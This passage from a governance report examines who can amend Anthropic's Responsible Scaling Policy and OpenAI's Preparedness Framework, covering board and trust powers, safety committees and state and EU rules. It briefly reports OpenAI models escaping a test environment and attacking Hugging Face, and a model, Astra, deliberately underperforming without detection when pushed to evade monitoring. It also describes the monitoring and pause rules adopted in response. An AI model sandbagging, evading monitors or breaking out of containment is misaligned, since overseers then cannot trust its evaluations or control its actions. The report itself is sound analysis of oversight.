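This makes the activist takeover much less likely, since nobody can buy a majority of the general vote on the stock market. The remaining threat to the Trust's authority is from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Under one reported procedure, a committee of the board can refer some of the Trust's appointments or removals to a vote of employees. Employees may judge these decisions better than investors would, because many joined Anthropic for its mission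 and would notice if a safety policy became weaker. But they work for the executives whose proposal the Trust would be resisting, and many own stock that would lose value in a long delay.

The trustees can block a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They influence everything else through advice and their choice of directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), published shortly before the listing, described the Trust as able to stop company decisions, which is true only in this narrow sense.

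### Directors, trustees and empty seats

On 7 October 2026 the board had six members, according to loops. Dario Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi and Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, held the three seats that the general vote now fills. The Trust had elected the other three: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft chief financial officer Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, resigned in May.

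The Trust therefore has a majority of board seats, but its appointees were a majority of the sitting directors only from 14 April, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, until Kreps left in May. Only one RSP amendment clearly took effect in that period. That was version 3.2, on 29 April, which gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. The timing may be a coincidence, because the board could have settled the text before Narasimhan arrived, and nobody has reported that the directors divided over it. The Trust's appointees had also backed the far more contentious February rewrite.

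Under the listing documents, the Trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. It can fill the other three freely, the same number as the founders, so its majority depends on the fourth. Headlines about the Trust's "control" of the board usually omit this condition.

Four people held the Trust's five places at the time of the listing:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original trustees still serving.
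- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October.

The fifth seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected Cuéllar's judgment as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and barring them from working at the company for a year or two after they leave the trust would protect that independence better than a rule against owning shares.

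Existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote. Each term lasts one year, and there is no limit on how many terms a person may serve. The trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they fill a vacancy, which gives the company time to object, but the company has no vote on the appointment.

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports this view. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety organization Alignment Research Center. None of the four trustees at the time of the listing built a career on the technical safety of AI, though Stubbs advises the US government on national security science and Fontaine knows defense policy. These trustees can judge whether a process was fair or an argument honest, but without outside advice they would find it harder to tell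 whether a redefined capability threshold had weakened the RSP.

### If the Trust opposed a weaker policy

Suppose the board has the same six members as in October, and management wants to loosen the protections for models that could help people make biological weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the amendment, the board consults the trustees, and all four trustees object.

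The objection does not stop the vote. If all three of the Trust's directors support the objection and the other three support management, the vote is tied. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Proposing a policy is not normally a conflict. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei would in effect vote twice on his own proposal, and the amendment would pass.

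A fourth director who shared the trustees' view would reverse the outcome, 4–3. The trustees' best move would therefore be to fill their empty seat before the vote, but if that seat needs additional approval, whoever must approve the appointment could keep the board evenly split by refusing. If the Trust instead dismissed one of its three directors for siding with management and had no successor ready, it would still lose, with two votes against the founders' three.

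The Trust can probably act quickly under the law, since it holds the only share of its class and does not need other stockholders' support. In practice it has been slow, and Kreps's seat was still empty more than four months after he left. The board can amend the RSP without a notice period, so trustees who learned of a proposal in the week of the vote could hardly find, vet and elect a director in time. A majority of the four trustees is three, so if the majority rule for choosing new trustees also applies to directors, two trustees who preferred to avoid a confrontation could block any action.

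Directors chosen by the Trust would not have to follow its wishes. They owe duties to the company and must use their own judgment to balance the interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. The Trust can decline to keep a director who balances these badly, but it cannot tell directors how to vote.

If the trustees replaced directors only after the amendment had passed, the new majority could refuse any further loosening. But since directors cannot propose amendments, it could restore the old text only by persuading the two executives who can, or by replacing the chief executive. The founders would then have strong reason to use the ways around the Trust: the extra approval for one seat, the employee vote on an appointment or removal, and the override that Mowshowitz describes.

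OpenAI's history suggests how such a confrontation might go. Its board had clear legal authority to fire Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to safety concerns, so the parallel is not close. Still, employees who can threaten to leave together have power beyond what a charter gives them, and at Anthropic they would also have some formal votes.

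Outside stockholders could do little to help the trustees. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that an investor or group may sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of a specified pool of voting shares for a year, and must keep that stake until the case ends. The pool excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. An investor who first bought shares at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The voting trustees, the company and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement without meeting this test.

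The Trust therefore has little power over a single amendment unless it prepares in advance. It has more influence when it chooses directors, long before any dispute, because it can pick people who would ask hard questions about a weaker policy. Filling the fourth seat with someone who understands AI safety would do more for the RSP than any objection the trustees could make during consultation.

### What the filing tells investors about safety decisions

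According to Sharma, the listing documents state that a specialist team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and that the company then decides case by case. The results *may* lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. A board committee on safety and risk helps to oversee this. The documents do not make the RSP a fixed promise to investors, and Sharma has to use the RSP itself, a separate policy, to explain who decides when a risk assessment is good enough.

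Because of that separation, some of the Trust's powers are more secure than others. Its right to elect directors is in the charter, and before the listing nobody could convert its special share without its consent. Its veto over certain Risk Reports and its right to approve outside reviewers are only in the RSP, which the board can amend without the trustees' consent. In a dispute over the policy, the board could therefore remove these two powers, which are the most relevant to safety, more easily than the right to elect directors.

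Lawyers have also found the filing vague about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement that management defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company could largely decide for itself how to measure its benefit to society. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a notice to investors that, beyond admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will not slow the development of frontier AI unless the rest of the industry does too. That is consistent with the February rewrite of the RSP, and it means a stockholder could not easily complain that a weaker policy had broken a promise.

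### Protection from investors and from founders

Supporters of the structure can argue that it protects Anthropic's mission by leaving little power to people who only want a return. Amazon, Google and the suppliers that bought stock at the listing cannot vote out a director for supporting an expensive delay. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also helps. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him unfit to run the platform, whereas a public benefit corporation may weigh other factors. According to Fortune (2026), a Harvard Law paper written before the listing judged Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. The share classes have since made that warning less urgent.

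These points are good, but they concern outside pressure. A weaker RSP would come from the chief executive, not from Amazon or a hedge fund. He proposes amendments, votes on them, may break a tie, and belongs to the group that fills three of the seven seats, including his own. The Trust's four seats, one conditional and one empty in October, are the structure's check on that group. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the prospectus warns that the company's governance may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers.

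Founder control need not be bad for safety. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Dario Amodei held back the Mythos-class models for months at a considerable commercial cost. Someone who trusts the founders more than the stock market may prefer this structure to one in which the Trust is stronger but investors also have votes. The objection is that it offers little protection if the founders prove untrustworthy, or if they sincerely come to believe that a looser policy is necessary. Frazier called choosing five trustees for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the seven founders is a similar gamble.

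Financial commitments can also influence people who cannot be outvoted. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Supplier contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay. Sharma suggests that boards test whether they could afford a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. At the average rate, about $17 billion of Anthropic's commitments would fall due in that time, and the company kept about $117 billion from the share sale, so it could afford the delay even if it lost some revenue. It might not be able to afford a pause of several years, which Karnofsky feared the old RSP might require.

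Once departures leave fewer than three founders, their special share will end after 90 days. The Trust will keep its four board seats, and Class A stockholders will elect the other three directors. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on. Today's trustees or their successors will choose the trustees who hold that power, so the appointments the Trust makes now, while it can still be overruled, will partly determine who decides on the RSP when the founders no longer can.

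## OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI rewrote the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, sixteen months after publishing a first version labelled "beta". By then its board had a committee that could hold back an unsafe model. But unlike Anthropic's RSP, the new framework let executives amend it without a vote by any director.

### The committee and its power over releases

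OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, according to its progress report for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). At first the committee only made recommendations, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. It spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and then reported to the full board.

OpenAI made the committee independent that September, and Altman left it. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release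 until the company had dealt with its concerns.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said the committee would approve a planned "integrated safety and security framework" with clear criteria for launching models. It did not explain whether this would be a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate document. In February 2025, OpenAI described an update to the Preparedness Framework as "forthcoming". It mentioned the committee's power to delay releases but did not mention any power to approve the update.

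Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a release delay. He said its questions and requests for more data had held up other models too, and he reported no pushback. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal advocates and the group Encode AI that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring.

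This is better evidence of an active board committee than anything Anthropic has published about its board, but it concerns model launches rather than changes to the framework. The committee can stop a launch because the company has to brief it beforehand. If management raised the threshold for dangerous cyber abilities, the committee could still hold back a particular model, but it would be asking for more caution than the company's written standard required.

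### What the attorneys general required

Until October 2025 OpenAI's business was a company under the control of a nonprofit. OpenAI then turned it into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the agreement of those in California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the resulting documents, a memorandum with California and a "statement of no objection" from Delaware. Several affect who controls safety decisions:

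- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees the company's safety and security practices.
- The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe meetings of the company's board.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
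- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

The attorneys general also listed six actions that the company cannot take without the Foundation's written approval, including changing the mission, selling major assets and amending the company's governance guidelines. Amending the Preparedness Framework is not on that list, or among the changes for which the Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice.

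The committee may nevertheless have a vote on the framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements provide for a contract that lets the committee approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security". If that phrase has its ordinary meaning, it covers rewriting the main safety policy, and the chief executive can no longer adopt a new version alone, even if the 2025 text allows it. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained its scope, and the approval right might cover only individual releases.

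The directors' duty to put the mission first applies only when directors make the decision, and the framework assigns decisions about its own text to the chief executive or a designee. Altman, the chief executive, is also a director, but a designee doesn't have to be, so the duty may not cover every change.

The committee also depends heavily on the company it oversees. Its members are part-time directors, and the Not For Private Gain campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them with oversight. Every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements required at least one more director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one when the campaign reported in September.

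Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same lawsuit that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics think he overlooked the Foundation's duty to supervise. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so his remark may be weak evidence of how the board sees that duty.

### How a change becomes policy

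Under an appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework, proposed changes to the framework go to the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews them and recommends what to do. A proposal to let development of a Critical model continue under close monitoring, instead of requiring a halt, would follow this procedure. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any point on which the group needs a final decision.

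The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who can reject it or decide without waiting for it. OpenAI states that the group's members cannot "filibuster". The new rule could therefore take effect over their objection or before they finish discussing it.

The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review the decision and demand reports. The board can then reverse the decision or order a different course. But OpenAI does not have to show the committee a draft and sets no deadline for telling it about a change, so staff could resume training under a new rule before the directors discuss it.

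The beta version of December 2023 gave management the same final say but asked more of whoever proposed a change.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The Preparedness team or any other team, with draft wording and the evidence for and against | Not specified, though the Safety Advisory Group may recommend updates after reviewing new research |
| Who makes a recommendation | The Safety Advisory Group | The Safety Advisory Group |
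| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive or a designee |
| The board's part | Receives documents without having to ask, and can reverse decisions | Its committee can see the process and require reports, and the board can reverse decisions |

Two of these differences could matter in a dispute. The old procedure required proposers to write down the evidence against their own change, which a skeptical director could have used. It also entitled the board to documents automatically. The 2025 version has a specialized committee, which is an improvement, but the committee may need to know enough to ask for the documents.

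It is also less clear now who maintains the framework. In 2023 OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for maintaining it and for recommending changes in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 text does not assign this job to any team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, the work is divided by risk area, and neither account identifies who is drafting the next framework.

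OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. A review that ended with no changes would satisfy this promise, so the lack of a new version in April 2026 doesn't show that OpenAI missed its deadline.

### What changed in April 2025

The beta version tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It now tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

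Persuasion failed this test largely because the framework defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Large-scale manipulation of an election could do great harm that this definition doesn't count. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society as a whole.

When OpenAI moved persuasion to the Model Spec and usage policies, it also removed it from the Safety Advisory Group's regular assessments. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec but not the framework. Its news page, *Safety*, lists an updated Model Spec on 29 October 2026.

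OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories", which it studies but does not test for in every covered release. OpenAI said this was because much of the relevant information is classified. It also split up model autonomy, keeping self-improvement among the tracked risks but making long-range autonomy a research category. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and OpenAI thought this threat was not yet understood well enough to track. The reclassification of long-range autonomy later contributed to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

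The rewrite also changed how OpenAI decides whether safeguards work. Previously, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on the model with the safeguards switched on, and the beta framework allowed a release only if the resulting score was "medium" or lower. OpenAI now calls this method flawed. For example, a model that refuses every test question may look safe even though a jailbreak would get the answers out of it. Staff now write a Safeguards Report that identifies each way the harm could happen and gives evidence that particular protections would prevent it. This is a better way to assess safeguards, but it replaces a score with a judgment, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision.

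### Adjusting safeguards when a rival does less

A new clause lets OpenAI change the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

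A competitor might release a model that can help novices make known biological weapons, and do almost nothing to screen its users. OpenAI could then relax its own identity checks, arguing that people it turns away would simply use the competitor's model. It could not remove every protection, because its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. But if the competitor later weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own further, so the clause slows a race to the bottom but does not rule one out.

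Because OpenAI's framework already contains this permission, using it would not count as an amendment and would follow the usual route from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive. Anthropic has no equivalent to OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay better than a weaker competitor's, but it needs approval from both the board and the Trust when such a comparison plays a major role in a Risk Report.

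When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was ready for release, it argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient on their own. It did not rely on the clause.

### The change OpenAI left off its list

OpenAI published a list of twelve main changes with the rewrite. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that the list omitted OpenAI's decision to stop requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. A tester might fine-tune a model on virology to find out how much it could help someone who had trained it the same way.

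In the 2023 version, OpenAI committed to testing models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, with no safeguards in place. The 2025 version keeps part of this by requiring evaluators to try to approximate the full ability an attacker could extract, using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. But it mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what they might do "if the weights will be released", and OpenAI rarely releases the weights of its leading models.

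A footnote also narrows testing. If a model has not crossed the High threshold, fine-tuned or compressed versions of it that OpenAI makes later ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in ability.

The closest entry on the list of changes is about adding "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities. Someone who read only the list would probably think testing had become more thorough, so Adler was right about the omission. The omission also matters for oversight, because a busy director might read the twelve entries without comparing the two long documents.

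A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI fine-tuned only an older, weaker model for such tests. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for testing by fine-tuning and that it was confident its methods were the best it could manage. That defends its technical choices but does not explain why its list of changes left out a commitment it was dropping.

A better defense is that the framework matches testing to the access an attacker will have. Someone who can only use a model through ChatGPT cannot retrain it. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model, the framework treats this as a significant change that may need a new assessment. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them without permission. Fine-tuning can also expose abilities that a model conceals during tests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra could deliberately underperform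 without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The framework calls for testing methods that overcome such behavior. Fine-tuning could be one of them, but the framework does not require it.

### Whether the committee shaped the rewrite

There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee reviewed, delayed or altered the 2025 rewrite. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership but does not mention the committee. The governance entry in the list of changes does the same, although the framework itself describes the committee's powers.

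The strongest reason to think the committee was involved in the rewrite is OpenAI's September 2024 promise that the committee would approve an integrated framework. The 2025 text partly fits that description, since it covers both safety and security and explains when a model may launch. However, OpenAI did not present it as the promised framework or report any approval.

Kolter's testimony doesn't fill this gap. The two formal requests were to delay models, and the published excerpts don't mention a policy. A committee willing to hold up products could also have pressed for changes to the framework, but there is no recorded decision by any director on OpenAI's rewrite, whereas Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite has at least a reported board vote.

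### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by using the model without the required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, and it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

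The disagreement comes from two neighboring columns of a table. In the column on the risks of High cyber ability, OpenAI warns that a model that can get around its controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The next column lists what OpenAI must do, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal use, but contains no condition about autonomy.

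The stricter reading fits the text better, because the condition appears only in the explanation of the risk, not in the column of requirements, where a reader would look for an exception. Elsewhere, OpenAI also lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential" response for any model that reaches High in a tracked category. OpenAI's reading still has some logic, since a safeguard against independent action is less useful for a model that cannot act independently.

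The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability", supported by evaluations of long-range autonomy, among the arguments that can satisfy the requirement. Instead of claiming an exception, OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the rule applied and tried to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to cause the harm. The main difference between the two readings is that the stricter one requires staff to present evidence of the model's limits and the Safety Advisory Group to assess whether it is good enough, while under OpenAI's reading the requirement doesn't apply if the company believes the model lacks autonomy.

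OpenAI read the condition into the existing table, which had the same effect for this model as adding it but left the text unchanged. Adding it would have been an amendment, which would have required a proposal and normally a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and readers could have compared the new wording with the old. The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but it has no special procedure for an unclear safeguard. Anthropic settled a similar uncertainty in July 2026 by amending the RSP, which at least required the board's approval.

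Not For Private Gain notes that some critics also allege the release broke California's AI safety law. Whether or not they are right, the episode shows that control over the wording matters less when the same executives can also decide what unclear wording means.

### New safeguards under the old text

The 2025 framework remained in force through 2026. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the "foundation" of its approach. OpenAI had expected to update the framework but released Astra under it without doing so first. The framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards for a Critical model, but does not require those safeguards to appear in the framework itself.

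OpenAI specified many of them elsewhere. In July, some of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI was already tightening security when it became concerned about Astra. For its previous leading model and anything more capable, it now required stronger isolation wherever models run code, and automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

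These rules are demanding, and OpenAI accepted disruption to its work to introduce them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week training pause as the company's first pause in any part of AI development for safety reasons. But because the rules are outside the framework, OpenAI could relax the 30-minute target or narrow the range of monitored work without amending the framework. OpenAI's posts about Astra in August and September do not mention the Safety and Security Committee approving either the new standards or the release.

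Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising protections that the framework should have specified in advance. The criticism is fair, although a standard written in early 2025 might have missed the weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack exposed. OpenAI could have introduced the protections at once and then added them to the framework before releasing Astra, but it released the model before finishing the rewrite.

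At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It proposed requiring developers to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration. It did not explain whether these rules would become part of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release.

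OpenAI appears to have published no new version of the framework by early December 2026, almost twenty months after the rewrite. The next version will be the first since the restructuring, and so the first to which the committee's contractual right of approval could apply. If OpenAI reports that the committee approved it, or publishes the contract, outsiders will be able to tell whether that right covers the framework as well as the models.

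## OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the legal rules on changing a framework

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a new document to comply and kept their older policy. Each company's rules for changing one document do not automatically apply to the other.

### What California and New York require

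California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risks, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to design a policy for advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, but must publish a description of them and follow it. This duty covers companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model.

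A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may decide that no change is needed. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The legislature did not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company makes the first judgment about which changes count. A change can take effect before it is published and does not need a state official's approval. The company may redact passages for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

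SB 53 does not require a board, or anyone else in particular, to approve a change. The company must describe how it updates the framework and what internal governance it uses, but it chooses those arrangements itself. A large developer must also let staff who work on safety risks report suspected violations anonymously, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who saw colleagues change the framework without following the published procedure could report it this way, and directors not accused in the report would normally hear of it within three months. Because the report would come after the change, it would not give directors a chance to vote on it beforehand.

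Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Violations include a company's failure to comply with its own framework, so each company decides, through what it writes there, whether the law requires a board vote on amendments. Skipping the vote would break state law if the framework said the board must approve every amendment, but would be lawful if it let the legal department make them.

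New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that brought it close to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) has the same annual review and 30-day rule for material changes as California's law. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, including updates, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. Neither law requires board approval.

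The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, private citizens cannot sue.

New York could still become stricter because the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the department before they operate a model in the state. The Act requires the statement to include owners and contact details, but the office can ask for more and might ask who approves changes to the framework.

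State Senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced two bills that would go further. One would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That bill was in committee in May 2026, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The other, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, concerns outside verifiers who would check whether a developer complies with its framework. Current law in both states doesn't limit what a company can remove from its framework, but a minimum standard would, whoever approved the removal.

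### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. These companies can show compliance by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published the final version of the Code on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Companies that sign it accept more detailed rules on amending their frameworks than either American law contains.

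The relevant part of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to assess its framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market and every 12 months after that. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company will fail to follow it. Such grounds include serious incidents, near misses and major changes in what a model can do. The assessment must consider whether the framework will suit the company's models over the next year, list any failures to follow the framework, with reasons, and set out a plan to fix problems that might recur.

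The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 and the concern about Astra in August look like grounds for an early assessment by OpenAI. OpenAI may well have carried one out, but outsiders would not necessarily know, because the Code does not require a company to publish it.

Every update, even a minor one, needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the company changed the text. The company must also give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of the text being "confirmed". It only has to publish a summary of the framework and its updates, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

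The Code comes closest to an approval rule in its glossary, which defines a framework as confirmed when it "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The company must also describe in the framework how it will determine that an update is confirmed. The definition presupposes that someone will approve each update, but the company decides who. A vote of the full board would qualify, as apparently would one executive's signature.

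The Code's rules on boards concern responsibility for managing risk in general. A company must assign oversight of its risk management to the supervisory side of its board or to another suitable independent body, such as a council. One way to satisfy the rule is to give this job to a board committee, make senior executives responsible for the risks their work creates, and have a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitor them. Boards must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code mentions a board approving a related document only in a passage on smaller companies. It suggests that such a company's board might approve the framework assessment, which reports on how well the framework is working and does not change its text.

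The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows it to fine a provider. Any fine would be for breaking the Act, since the Code is voluntary. But a company that signs the Code and ignores it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

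| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable |
| Review of the framework | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds for concern |
| Publishing a change | Material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Same as California | A summary, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
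| Telling the regulator | No separate duty | No separate duty in the Act | Full text within five business days of internal approval |
| Board approval of a change | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the company must say how it approves updates |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

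### How OpenAI changes its compliance document

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. It serves as the company's framework under that law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

The document covers some risks that OpenAI had stopped tracking in the Preparedness Framework or dropped from it. Nuclear and radiological weapons are back, and so is manipulation of public opinion, because the Code requires every signatory to assess it. The threshold for harm is also much lower than in the Preparedness Framework. Following California's definition, OpenAI counts a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Lawmakers have therefore changed what OpenAI's published policies cover, although the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and warns that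 it may change that part substantially.

Section 7 of the document explains how OpenAI will make such changes. These people and groups may propose one:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the head of safety systems
- the head of preparedness
- the chief information security officer
- the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel
- executive leadership

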